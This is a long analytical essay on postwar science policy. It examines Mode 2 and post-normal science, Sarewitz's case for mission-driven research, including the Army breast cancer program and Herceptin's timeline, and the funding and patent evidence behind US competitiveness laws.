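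Finally, quality control includes more than scientific merit. Reviewers may also ask whether a solution would be affordable or acceptable to the public. The Defense Department's breast cancer research program, begun in the early 1990s, gives patients a vote on the panels that score proposals. Gibbons and colleagues knew that scientists feared lower standards, and answered that a wider range of expertise need not produce worse work. That is true, but it doesn't help a funder tell when standards have fallen.

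### Socially robust knowledge

Many people called for a new social contract around the time of the 1999 World Conference on Science. The science journalist David Dickson describes the usual proposal, in which the public keeps paying and scientists commit to topics of direct value to society. In his 1999 Nature article *Science's new social contract with society*, Gibbons asked for a bigger change.

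Under the old contract, scientists owed society reliable knowledge, meaning results that other specialists could replicate and agree on. Gibbons wanted a new contract to require knowledge that was also "socially robust". Such knowledge is valid both inside and outside the laboratory. Researchers achieve this by involving a wider group of experts, including lay people with relevant experience. People are also less likely to contest knowledge that the public has helped to produce.

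Gibbons's main example was genetically modified organisms. He argued that specialists' findings about their health effects might be reliable but would not be socially robust until a much wider group had taken part. He conflated two kinds of robustness. A finding can survive tests in more places, or more people can accept it, and neither guarantees the other. Field trials in ten countries might confirm that a crop is safe without persuading anyone who distrusts the company that sells it.

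Gibbons also saw the collapse of the Superconducting Super Collider as a failure of social robustness, because particle physicists had not persuaded other scientists and politicians of the collider's value. This view fits the project's narrow political support, but the physics was sound, as CERN's discovery of the Higgs boson later showed.

The proposed contract is also vague about enforcement. Gibbons feared that more demands for public accountability would make researchers defensive. He wanted them to accept accountability voluntarily, in open networks that would create their own audit systems. This looks a lot like self-regulation by a larger group, and it leaves the delegation problem unsolved, because a funder still has to decide what to do when a network audits itself badly.

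In 2001, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons published a fuller version in *Re-Thinking Science*. They argued that the state, the market, culture and science no longer had clear borders, so society could now "speak back" to science. They called the place where this happens the agora, after the public square of a Greek city. There, experts, companies and citizens argue about what the problem is as well as how to solve it.

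The book also corrected the earlier one, whose phrase "context of application" suggests that researchers can know in advance who will use their work. It added a "context of implication", which includes consequences nobody can yet foresee. Gibbons had already suggested that every research proposal might include a plan for finding the people it could affect. Unlike most of the theory, this is something a funder could require, although the plan might easily become a formality.

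Their boldest claim was that the core values supposed to define science might be an illusion. The history of the American misconduct rules counts against this, because scientists and officials argued for years about which borderline cases counted as misconduct, but neither side defended making up data.

### Was Mode 2 new?

In 1997 the sociologist Peter Weingart asked whether Mode 2 was old wine in new bottles. He thought the changes were real mainly in fields close to policy, such as environmental research, and that the book had generalized from them. Benoît Godin, the historian of science statistics, argued in 1998 that the book was "performative", meaning that it helped bring about the future it claimed to observe.

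The innovation scholars Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff went further in 2000. According to the encyclopedia article *Mode 2*, they held that Mode 2 is how science actually operates and that Mode 1 is a construct scientists built to justify their autonomy when science was still a fragile institution. This resembles Edgerton's argument that critics largely invented the linear model, but Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff attribute the invention of Mode 1 to scientists defending their own institution.

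Much in American history supports these critics. The wartime research office brought university scientists, companies and military officers together in temporary projects, and the users helped to choose the problems. These projects had at least two of the five attributes half a century before the book appeared, but the public had no part in judging the work. If anything about Mode 2 was new, it was probably reflexivity and the wider quality control, which are the hardest attributes to measure.

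Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons replied in *'Mode 2' Revisited* (2003) that both of their books were reflective essays meant to supply a new language for research, not empirical studies. This is only half convincing, because the 1994 book had said there was enough empirical evidence to show that a distinct set of practices was emerging, and had called Mode 2 irreversible.

They were franker about other weaknesses. They called Mode 2 a project as well as a concept, which comes close to conceding Godin's point. They also observed that the people with the most to gain had welcomed it most warmly, including politicians who wanted a better link between science and innovation and nurse researchers who used the idea to reduce their subordination to medical research. And they admitted that they had neglected power. The historian Dominique Pestre had objected that they made the changes sound inevitable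 when governments and other institutions had chosen them. Mikulski's 60 percent instruction was one such choice, since a different subcommittee might never have written it.

Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff offered a rival account, the triple helix. Its three strands are universities, industry and government, and each increasingly takes on some of the others' work. Universities start companies, for instance, and governments act as investors. In *Le «Mode 2» et la globalisation des systèmes d'innovation «nationaux»*, Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz describe flows of knowledge as a new way of coordinating society, alongside markets and political control.

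The triple helix keeps the three institutions distinct, whereas Mode 2 tends to merge them into a network. The triple helix also leads to more specific questions. *The Triple Helix as a model for innovation studies* (1998), for example, asks why places with plenty of research, such as Sweden and metropolitan New York, had been slow to create high-tech industries. New York City's 2026 deal for a share of a university laboratory's revenue fits the model well. But Gibbons most wanted to bring in patients, residents and others who aren't researchers, companies or officials, and the triple helix has no obvious place for them.

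### Testing the five claims separately

Hessels and van Lente (2008), in *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, reviewed the debate and compared Mode 2 with seven other accounts of how science was changing. They concluded that Mode 2 identified important trends but had severe conceptual problems, and recommended investigating its five main claims one at a time. This is sensible because the examples above show that a project can easily have some of the attributes without the others. The Human Genome Project, for example, funded work on ethics without giving the public much say over the science.

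Of the features attributed to Mode 2, the context of application has the best support. Nowotny and colleagues pointed to research councils that had once funded the best proposals in any subject and now set themes in advance. American agencies had made much the same change, although they had also funded research for practical purposes throughout the Cold War.

The claim about diverse sites is only half right. *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research* finds that over four decades, the share of basic research published by companies and government laboratories fell sharply in every country it examined. The universities' share rose, and so did the number of partnerships between universities and other sectors. Mode 2 and the triple helix would both predict more partnerships, but the 1994 book led readers to expect the universities' share to fall, because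 it said they were undermining their own monopoly by training so many competent researchers.

Companies may still be doing research that they don't publish, and the same study found that their share of patents had grown. Germany is a useful comparison because it has a strong system of research institutes outside the universities. *Germany's Science Production Engines* reports that universities there publish three articles for every one from the institutes. But the university sector is much larger, and the two produce similar amounts relative to their size.

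Evidence on the other three attributes is thin. *What can bibliometrics tell us about changes in the mode of knowledge* (2012) described the results of earlier tests as "at best, rather ambiguous". It then examined the most cited work in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and found some evidence of a shift toward Mode 2 over two decades. Governments and universities use bibliometrics to assess research, so the field was more likely than most to show such a shift.

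Measuring researchers by their publications may also work against wider quality control. *Changing struggles for relevance in eight fields of natural science* (Hessels, van Lente and colleagues, 2011) studied Dutch researchers and found that pressure to publish can counteract pressure to be useful. If funders ask for practical results but reward journal articles, researchers will probably prioritise the articles.

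*The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mainstream journals in science, engineering and medicine publish over 3.5 million papers a year. Defenders of Mode 2 can respond to such figures by arguing that its knowledge resides in people and teams as much as in papers, so counting papers will miss it. If they are right, the best available data can neither confirm nor refute the thesis. Seventeen years after the book, *Revisiting Mode 2 at Noors Slott* (Gibbons, Limoges and Scott, 2011) still listed bibliometrics among the areas for researchers to explore.

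Recent appeals to the social contract have mostly used simpler terms. In *Science must reinforce its social contract*, Gluckman describes an exchange in which science receives support and demonstrates its value in return. He worries that governments are becoming more prescriptive, and wants scientists to explain themselves better and stay connected to society's needs. This exchange is closer to the contract Lubchenco offered in 1997 than to Gibbons's joint production of knowledge.

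### Post-normal science

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz began from a different problem. Governments were asking scientists about environmental risks that nobody fully understood, and had to make decisions before anybody did. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), they called issues "post-normal" when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science*, the article is still the most cited in the journal *Futures*.

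The theory rests on a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis shows how uncertain people are about the system in question. The vertical axis shows the decision stakes, which include the costs, benefits and values of everyone involved. Three zones spread outward from the corner where both are low, and each larger zone contains the smaller ones. Ordinary basic research sits at that corner.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Decision stakes | Who judges the work |
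|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical, so standard routines can handle it | Small, with one clear purpose | Scientific peers and users |
| Professional consultancy | About which methods and theories to rely on, so it takes personal judgment | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Peers, users and clients |
| Post-normal science | About whether anyone understands the system, or about what is right | Conflicting purposes among many groups | Everyone with a stake |

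The problem of rising seas, which Funtowicz and Ravetz discuss, can pass through all three zones. Suppose a port city wants to know how to prepare. Measuring the present sea level is applied science, because the instruments have known errors and any competent technician should get the same answer. Designing a sea wall is professional consultancy, because the engineer has to decide which flood model to trust and how large a safety margin the client needs, and another good engineer might design a different wall.

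The city must also decide whether to defend a low-lying district or move its residents. The forecast now depends on three uncertain things: future emissions, how the climate responds to them, and how the sea responds to the climate. Residents, taxpayers and later generations want different things, and the city has to start early because rebuilding takes decades. These conditions make the decision a case for post-normal science. Measurements still matter, but they can't settle the question, and a plan the residents reject will fail however good the engineering is.

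Funtowicz and Ravetz would therefore bring the residents into an "extended peer community", which would check the quality of the evidence as well as debate the plan. Residents may know which streets flood first, or that an official map is wrong. An issue can also move back toward the corner as evidence accumulates. Governments agreed that lead in petrol was an unacceptable danger before they had conclusive proof, and the continuing debate prompted new research.

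The diagram has no units, so people can disagree about where an issue belongs. Its outer boundary is a more serious problem, because Funtowicz and Ravetz count an issue as post-normal if either uncertainty or the stakes are high. A question that scientists understand well, such as the safety of a long-established vaccine, could then become post-normal just because enough people are angry about it. It is hard to see why more anger should change who is competent to judge the data. The theory would be easier to defend if it required both high uncertainty and high stakes.

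A project can be Mode 2 without being post-normal, or post-normal without being Mode 2. A university and a car company developing a battery together are doing Mode 2 research, but no urgent public decision depends on it. A climate scientist working alone within one discipline is doing Mode 1 research, but the results may enter a post-normal dispute as soon as a city relies on them. Mode 2 mainly changes who does the research under the postwar bargain, while post-normal science changes who checks it. Guston's boundary organizations also let nonscientists help check research, but through a permanent office with defined duties.

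### Do extended peer communities weaken expertise?

An obvious objection is that people who cannot follow the science will judge it by whether they like the answer. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that they don't dispute scientists' competence in their accepted areas of work, but that experts may lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice, while affected people have a strong reason to examine official reassurances. They argue that including affected people improves the evidence, and say explicitly that their case does not depend on a general wish for more democracy. In *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) still argued that science is too important to leave to scientists alone.

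They also admit that some participants treat scientists as paid advocates or ignore any evidence against their own side. They ask whether such people belong in the community, but give no rule for deciding. This is a large omission, because a funder or an agency would need that rule before it could invite anyone. The omission is more worrying because they suggest that complementary medicine might be a model case of post-normal science, and many of its treatments have stayed popular after failing in controlled trials.

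AIDS research shows both the benefit and the drawback of involving patients. Patients and activists examined the researchers' choice of problems, and Funtowicz and Ravetz thought it wrong to make sufferers depend entirely on the zeal of scientists and manufacturers. They accepted that scientists would find it harder to run blinded trials in which some patients received no treatment. But those trials are often the best way to learn whether a drug works, and patients needed to know that more than anyone.

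Lyme disease, another of their examples, suggests a limit to what lay experience can establish. Residents noticed a pattern of vague symptoms in their town that specialists had missed, and this led scientists to a previously unknown disease carried by ticks. Some patient groups later campaigned for months of antibiotics to treat a chronic form of the disease, although controlled trials found little or no lasting benefit. Personal experience cannot show whether such a long course works, because patients often get better or worse for other reasons and cannot separate those from the effect of the drug.

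## Sarewitz's case that science drifts without technological missions

Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted patients and residents to help check scientific evidence. Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, put more trust in checking whether anyone can use the science to make something that works. In "Saving Science" (2016), an essay in *The New Atlantis*, he argued that the freedom scientists won after the war had made much of their work unreliable as well as useless.

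The essay extended an older argument. Sarewitz had worked for the House science committee in George Brown's time, and his book *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996) attacked five beliefs behind the postwar bargain:

- More science always brings more public benefit.
- Any sound line of basic research is as likely as any other to prove useful.
- Scientists do their duty to the public by keeping their results sound.
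- Science can settle political disputes.
- Scientists have no responsibility for what follows from new knowledge.

The book mostly questioned what good research did for the public. By 2016 Sarewitz also doubted that much of the research was good.

### The argument in steps

Sarewitz's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The great technologies of the Cold War came mainly from research that the military steered toward its own needs, and much less from what Bush called the "free play of free intellects".
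2. Trying to make a technology work tests the science behind it, since nobody can build a working jet on false physics. In Sarewitz's words, "Technology keeps science honest."
3. Researchers who never face such a test answer only to other researchers, who reward new and striking results whether or not they are true.
4. Governments increasingly ask about diets, economies and ecosystems, which vary so much that good studies can support several answers. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-science" in 1972. More research on them can produce more papers without settling anything.
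5. Public research that is supposed to improve people's lives should therefore start from practical problems, and scientists should answer to the people who have those problems.

The claims about the Cold War and about honesty need separate evidence, because the first concerns usefulness and the second concerns truth, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### How far the military steered research

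The first digital computer cost about $500,000 in the mid-1940s and had no immediate commercial use. The military wanted it to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, but the Air Force and Navy paid to improve them for decades because they expected jets to perform better in combat. Military orders also kept the transistor industry going in the early and mid-1950s. Sarewitz traces 11 of the 13 technologies essential to the iPhone to military investment.

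By Sarewitz's figures, federal spending on basic research rose from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, about twentyfold after inflation. At universities it rose more than fortyfold. Sarewitz takes this growth as proof of how well Bush's "beautiful lie" worked on politicians. The figures are a poor measure of how much research had no practical aim, because much of what the NIH counts as basic research is meant to lead to treatments for disease.

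The history supports Sarewitz on who paid and why, but the kind of "steering" varied widely across these examples. The military helped the transistor industry largely by buying its products. With jet engines, it set performance goals and paid for years of engineering. In computing, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, built up an academic field at a few universities and left researchers a lot of freedom. The reviews after the Mansfield Amendment showed that the military had steered some of its other university research just as lightly.

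Sarewitz also began with technologies that succeeded, which was a weakness of Project Hindsight too. A fair test would include programs that the military steered just as firmly but that produced little. The essay mentions two troubled programs, missile defense and the F-35 fighter, but only to explain why the Pentagon has become less inventive.

The Pentagon's retreat from university research in the 1970s is better evidence, since science-based invention fell in the fields that lost funding. This shows that the defense funding was valuable, but not whether the Pentagon's direction mattered, because researchers lost both at the same time.

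### The Army breast cancer program

Sarewitz's main example from outside weapons research is Fran Visco, a Philadelphia trial lawyer who learned in 1987 that she had breast cancer. She became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition. In February 1992 the coalition brought together scientists, who agreed they could make good use of another $300 million for research. The coalition named its campaign "$300 Million More", according to its *Department of Defense Breast Cancer Research Program (DOD BCRP) Highlights*. Congress found most of the money in the defense budget, which the 1990 budget law kept separate from domestic spending.

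The original plan was to pass most of it on to the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH. But the institute's director told Visco that priorities there followed researchers' own interests and were hard to change. An Army general promised her "a seat at the table", and the Army kept the program.

The Institute of Medicine's *U.S. Army Breast Cancer Research Program* describes how the program worked. Congress provided $210 million for 1993, and by 1997 the Army had reviewed over 7,000 proposals and funded about 800. One set of panels scored proposals for scientific merit. A second panel of scientists, doctors and patient advocates then chose among those that scored well, based on the program's goals. From 1995, each merit panel also included two full voting members who had had breast cancer.

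Scientists still had more influence than Sarewitz's account suggests. The program's 1993 plan made scientific excellence the first criterion and relevance the second. Until 1995 the second panel also divided the research money roughly in proportion to the proposals it received, so applicants largely set the agenda. If 60 percent of the proposals were in basic science, the panel set aside about 60 percent of the money for it.

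The program steered research more firmly from 1996, when it made eradicating breast cancer its mission. It moved more money into awards for untested ideas, which required only a five-page proposal and no preliminary data. Some panel members objected that earlier rounds had not attracted enough good proposals of this kind.

After the program had received $2 billion, a disappointed Visco asked what there was to show for it and complained of a "lemming effect" in which researchers rushed from one fashionable gene or protein to the next. Sarewitz's explanation is that the Army could choose grants but couldn't coordinate everyone else involved in developing a treatment, the way the Pentagon did with weapons. That may be right, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can credit steering for any program that succeeds and blame too little steering for any that disappoints.

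The coalition then began managing research itself. In 2010 it started a project to develop a preventive vaccine, and it set a 2020 deadline for ending breast cancer. Visco could use the deadline to hold scientists to account, but it passed and the disease had not been ended.

### What the Army did for Herceptin

According to Sarewitz, the Army program quickly produced results. Its first grants, in 1993–94, went partly to a project by Dennis Slamon of the University of California, Los Angeles, that NIH reviewers had turned down several times. Sarewitz writes that the Army's studies "led directly to the development of the drug Herceptin", which treats breast cancers that have too much of a protein called HER2.

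The dates rule this out. The table draws on the American Association for Cancer Research's *25 Years of Trastuzumab* and MIT Technology Review's *Precision Medicine Pioneer* (2016). Trastuzumab is the drug's generic name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Scientists clone the human HER2 gene, and the NIH reports extra copies of it in breast tumor cells |
| 1987 | Slamon and colleagues link extra copies to a worse outlook for patients |
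| 1990 | The biotechnology company Genentech adapts a mouse antibody against HER2 for use in people |
| 1992 | Trials in patients begin, and Congress votes the Army's $210 million |
| September 1993 | The Army issues its first call for proposals |
| 1998 | The government approves Herceptin |

*Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*, a review of trials of targeted drugs, also dates the first patient study to 1992. DVIDS, the military's news service, reports that the program funded Slamon in 1993 to develop antibodies against breast cancer and calls the idea unheard-of at the time. By then, Genentech had been testing such an antibody in patients for about a year.

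The Army has also made a weaker claim. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *CDMRP Supports Breast Cancer Research to Develop a Cure* credits the program with supporting preliminary studies of whether Herceptin worked. Army money may well have helped Slamon's laboratory during the trials, but it was one source among several. Lewis's *Herceptin Earns Recognition in Breast Cancer Arsenal* reports that the cosmetics company Revlon put $13 million into the drug's development between 1989 and 1997, and outside estimates put Genentech's costs at $150 million to $200 million.

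*Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science"* (2016), a biologist's post on the Raj Laboratory blog, called Sarewitz's version "blatantly deceptive". That seems too harsh, since Slamon credited the patient advocates with the program's willingness to fund him. But patients did not join the merit panels until 1995, so any influence they had on the first grants must have come through the second panel.

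Defenders of basic research can also cite Herceptin to support their case. *Constructing narratives of heroism and villainy*, which compares Herceptin with a genetic test, begins the drug's story in Robert Weinberg's laboratory at MIT. Weinberg found the rat version of the gene while studying how cancer starts, and its medical importance was not obvious at first. In *Cuts to Research Funding Put New Breast Cancer Drugs at Risk* (August 2025), the patient website Breastcancer.org used Herceptin to argue against the Trump administration's research cuts.

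Part of Sarewitz's case still holds. Genentech at first declined to test the antibody in people. Paul and Zhou (2025), in *Six events that shaped antibody approvals in oncology*, write that the company reversed its decision after relentless pressure from doctors, patient groups, and some of its own scientists and executives. Outsiders helped move a promising drug from the laboratory to the clinic, as Sarewitz wants them to do, although they were pressing a company rather than choosing research grants.

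The Army has a better example in palbociclib, which slows the growth of some breast cancers. The program funded early laboratory tests of palbociclib and two related drugs, and all three reached the market between 2015 and 2017.

### Why so many results fail

Sarewitz argues that science has become unreliable, citing a biotechnology company that could reproduce only 6 of 53 "landmark" studies. He also cites a team that repeated 100 psychology experiments and got the original result in 39 percent of them. He adds that of 244 Alzheimer's compounds that reached trials between 2002 and 2012, regulators approved one, and it doesn't work very well.

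Most of these examples come from medical research, where scientists were already trying to solve a practical problem. The 53 landmark studies were mainly about cancer, and the company picked them because they might lead to drugs. If a practical goal were enough to make research reliable, more of these studies should have held up. The company did discover the failures because it was trying to make drugs, which is how Sarewitz thinks technology exposes bad science. Technology seems good at catching false results, but a practical goal does not prevent scientists from publishing them.

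Weak statistics can explain much of the problem without reference to autonomy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies confirm 80 percent of the true ideas and 5 percent of the false ones.

True findings: 0.80 × 100 = 80

False findings: 0.05 × 900 = 45

So 64 percent of the positive results are true. If the studies are too small and detect only 20 percent of the true ideas, they produce 20 true findings and still 45 false ones, and the share falls to 31 percent. The calculation does not depend on whether academic scientists or the military chose the ideas.

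It also shows why Sarewitz worries about "big data", the practice of searching huge data sets for patterns. If only one idea in 1,000 is true, fewer than 2 percent of the positive results will be true, even with the larger studies.

Career incentives make this worse. Scientists need publications to get grants and jobs, and journals prefer positive results, so scientists benefit from running small studies and reporting results selectively. Sarewitz describes these pressures well but thinks they do so much damage because research has lost the discipline of military goals. A simpler remedy is to change the rules. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one NIH institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. The quality of ordinary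 care and other things also changed, but the trials had a practical goal in both periods.

Physics is another problem for Sarewitz's theory. The physicists who detected gravitational waves had no product to test their results against, yet Sarewitz calls such discoveries magnificent and doesn't suggest that they are wrong. The essay borrows a good explanation from Weinberg, who observed that every hydrogen atom is the same as every other. Brains and tumors vary, so a result from one group may not hold in the next. But if that is why physics is more reliable than medicine, reliability depends more on the subject than on who steers the research.

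### Is research becoming less original?

Sarewitz also cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who predicted in 1963 that science would become less original as it grew. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published evidence in Nature that seemed to confirm his prediction. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that the average paper and the average patent had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century.

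Their measure depends on how later papers cite a new paper. If a later paper cites the new paper but not the older work it was based on, the new paper has probably replaced that work. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the new paper, −1 if it cites both the new paper and some of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average. If five of ten later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and three cite only the references, the score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

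A paper with no references gets the top disruptiveness score of 1 once anyone cites it, because later papers can't also cite its references. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) found that databases listed no references for 97 percent of the papers and 78 percent of the patents with the top score. Most of the original documents did have references, but the databases had missed them. Such errors became less common over time, so average scores fell. Excluding these records eliminated the decline in scores for papers and reduced it for patents.

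Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that they still found a large decline when they used their critics' preferred data and left out the suspect records. They added that nearly 100 studies had by then found a decline, some without using citations. Many of those studies rely on the same few databases, however, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Whether papers have become less disruptive is therefore still in dispute.

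Neither outcome would give Sarewitz's argument much support. The decline is harder to explain away for patents, which are closer to technology, but his essay suggests that the problem should be worse in papers. The measured fall in papers also begins in 1945, so it covers the decades when Sarewitz thinks the military was keeping science on course.

### The published replies

In 2017 The New Atlantis published seven letters about the essay, with Sarewitz's reply, under the title *Must Science Be Useful?*. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, agreed that the pressure to publish was producing unreliable work but thought Sarewitz had overstated his case. The essay quotes a chemist who could think of only one or two transformative breakthroughs from pure curiosity in the past century. Curry offered a longer list, including antibiotics, plate tectonics, nuclear fission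 and the X-ray methods that revealed the structure of DNA. He also argued that experiments test ideas strictly even when no technology depends on them, and complained that Sarewitz had said little about how to manage science beyond two military examples.

Other correspondents described useful things that nobody had planned. Michael Merrifield, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, pointed out that the World Wide Web came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The writer Kenneth Silber gave the example of rapamycin, which the drug company scientist Suren Sehgal found in soil from Easter Island in the early 1970s. The company had no use for it and planned to destroy it in 1983. Sehgal kept it in a freezer, and doctors now use it to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs.

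Sarewitz answered that many of these discoveries began with practical problems. Alexander Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he found penicillin. CERN's physicists built the Web because they needed to share information, and radio astronomy grew out of attempts to reduce noise on telephone calls.

The point about Fleming is fair, but the Web example weakens the theory. The physicists were solving their own problem, which they had only because governments paid them to study particles. If that counts as working on a practical problem, then almost any scientist who builds an instrument is working on one, and nobody outside science needs to steer research.

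Two letters raised difficulties that Sarewitz did not fully answer. Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard thought that science and technology sometimes benefit from close contact and sometimes from separation. Geneticists, for example, study fruit flies because they are good for experiments, regardless of whether anyone is interested in the flies themselves. Brooke Struck, a policy analyst, warned that users could capture research as easily as scientists had, since companies and governments often want what sells rather than what works. Sarewitz agreed that research needs a balance between rigor and relevance but left open how to design suitable institutions.

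Sarewitz conceded that governments should support some pure research for its own sake and protect it from demands for relevance. Following Weinberg, he suggested treating this research as an overhead cost of the whole technical enterprise, with politicians deciding what fraction to spend on it. His disagreement with Curry is therefore mostly about the size of that fraction, and neither proposed a number.

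### Stokes's quadrants

Much of this argument assumes that a scientist must choose between understanding and usefulness. The political scientist Donald Stokes rejected that assumption in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), which sorts research by whether the researcher wants to understand something fundamental and, separately, whether the researcher has a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
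|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research, such as Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Use-inspired basic research, such as Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Does not seek it** | Careful description, such as a guide to birds | Pure applied research, such as Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur learned how microbes live by trying to stop wine and milk from spoiling. The linear model suggests a single line from basic to applied research, and his work would belong at both ends. The OECD's "oriented" basic research similarly combines the search for basic knowledge with practical aims.

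Stokes's table describes the development of Herceptin better than Bush's or Sarewitz's account does. Slamon asked a basic question about tumors because the answer might help patients, which puts the 1987 study in Pasteur's quadrant. Adapting the mouse antibody for human use was closer to Edison's quadrant. Semiconductor research, which Sarewitz admires, also belongs mostly in Pasteur's quadrant.

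Stokes's table has limits as a guide for funders. It classifies research by motive, but the people involved may have different motives, as the physicists and the Navy did with the Stanford accelerator. A government also can't use the table to decide how much to spend on each kind of research.

### Does applied research lead to more patents?

If steering made research more useful, grants with a practical aim should contribute more to new products. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) tested something close to this in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, using 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent produced articles that companies later cited in their own patents. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act usually count the direct patents, so they may be missing most of the commercial value of NIH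 research.

Because nobody agrees on what makes a grant basic, the study compared grants in several ways.

| Comparison | Citations in company patents | Links to patents on approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at a disease or not | 35% of disease grants, 30% of the others | Similar numbers, though the other grants took longer |
| Focused on patients or not | Almost identical | Grants without this focus kept adding links for longer |
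| NIH asked for the research, or the scientist proposed it | Similar | Slightly more when the NIH had asked |

Li and colleagues found little sign that applied grants do clearly better, as Sarewitz would expect, or that basic grants do better in the long run, as Bush's admirers would expect. Even grants for work on simple organisms, with no disease in view, were almost as likely to contribute to a patent as grants for work on more complex ones.

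A citation in a patent is weak evidence that the research mattered, since applicants have legal reasons to cite earlier work. The study also compares grants within the NIH, whose whole mission is health, so it can't show what would happen if the agency had no mission or were managed the way the Pentagon managed jet engine development.

A related study, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015), measured how extra NIH funding affects private-sector patenting. Because the NIH may spend more on fields that are already promising, the study relied on a quirk in the funding rules. Panels of specialists score each proposal, and the NIH converts the score into a rank within that panel. Each disease institute then funds its proposals in order of rank until its money runs out. Two fields with equally good proposals can therefore receive different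 amounts, depending on what else their institutes have to fund. These differences are close to random, so the study could compare the patenting that followed.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.3 more patents by companies. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

This finding matters for anyone who wants to run research as Visco did. If the two results apply to a breast cancer program, the program would spend about $4.3 million per patent of any kind, but about $8.7 million per breast cancer patent. A manager who answered only to breast cancer patients would see half the benefit and might cancel projects that were well worth the money to the public. Jeff Marqusee, who ran environmental research for the Pentagon and whom Sarewitz holds up as a model, admitted that a wildlife project he had canceled for this kind of reason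 might have had useful spin-offs.

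## Economic competition as the reason to fund science: Japan, then China

Research funded by one country can benefit others as easily as research on one disease can benefit work on another. This complicates the argument that the government should fund science to beat an economic rival. That argument is as old as the postwar bargain. Bush warned in 1945 that a country dependent on others for basic knowledge would be "slow in its industrial progress and weak in its competitive position in world trade". For most of the next forty years, scientists could point to the Soviet threat instead.

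### Japan and the "Gathering Storm"

In the early 1980s Japanese companies were taking sales from American makers of cars, televisions and memory chips, and Japan's government had begun a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. Americans responded partly with research. In 1987 chipmakers founded Sematech, a research consortium to which the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. *Are we doing science right?* (Margonelli, 2024) quotes a 1984 description of research and innovation as "a prime force for economic development and job creation".

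Japan was an odd example for defenders of basic research to choose. Its companies had caught up largely by licensing foreign technology and improving their manufacturing, while Americans were winning most of the Nobel Prizes. If the United States was losing markets to a country that did much less science, the problem may have been in American factories rather than laboratories. Japan has since become a heavy spender on research. *Discovery*, a report from the NSF's statistics center (NCSES), puts Japan's research and development (R&D) spending at 3.62 percent of its economy, above the American 3.44 percent. Yet Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s. A banking crisis and an aging population explain much of the slow growth, which research spending did not prevent.

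The economic argument was therefore already in use when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Fragile Contract* (1994), Guston and Kenneth Keniston of MIT wrote that supporters of science now presented it as the way to win an economic contest instead of a military one. By then Japan's boom was over, and the United States had no obvious economic rival for a decade.

In 2005 two senators asked the National Academies what Congress should do to keep the country competitive. A committee led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, answered within months in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*. The title recalls Churchill's history of the years before the Second World War. The report recommended 20 actions, including recruiting 10,000 science and mathematics teachers a year and raising federal spending on basic research by 10 percent a year for seven years, which would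 nearly double it.

An early version of the report compared 600,000 new engineers a year in China with 70,000 in the United States. Researchers at Duke University pointed out that the Chinese figure included people with two- or three-year qualifications. Counting only bachelor's degrees, and including computer scientists in both countries, they got about 350,000 for China and 140,000 for the United States. China was still ahead, but by a factor of two and a half instead of more than eight. The committee corrected its numbers, but the original ones were already in wide circulation.

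### From the COMPETES Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress adopted much of the Augustine committee's advice in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which it renewed in 2010. These laws authorized larger budgets for the NSF but did not provide the money. An authorization sets how much Congress may spend on an agency, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, usually made every year by different committees. Members can therefore vote to authorize doubling an agency's budget without funding the increase.

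They have done so repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists both sums for every year since the agency began.

| Law | Authorized for the NSF | Appropriated that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 authorization | $3.5 billion for 1993 | $2.7 billion |
| 2002 authorization | $9.8 billion for 2007 | $5.9 billion |
| COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010 | $8.3 billion for 2013 | $6.9 billion |

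The NSF's biggest one-year gain in this period came from a 2009 law to revive the economy after the financial crisis, not from competition with a rival. The law gave the agency an extra $3 billion, which took its total for the year well above the level in the COMPETES Act.

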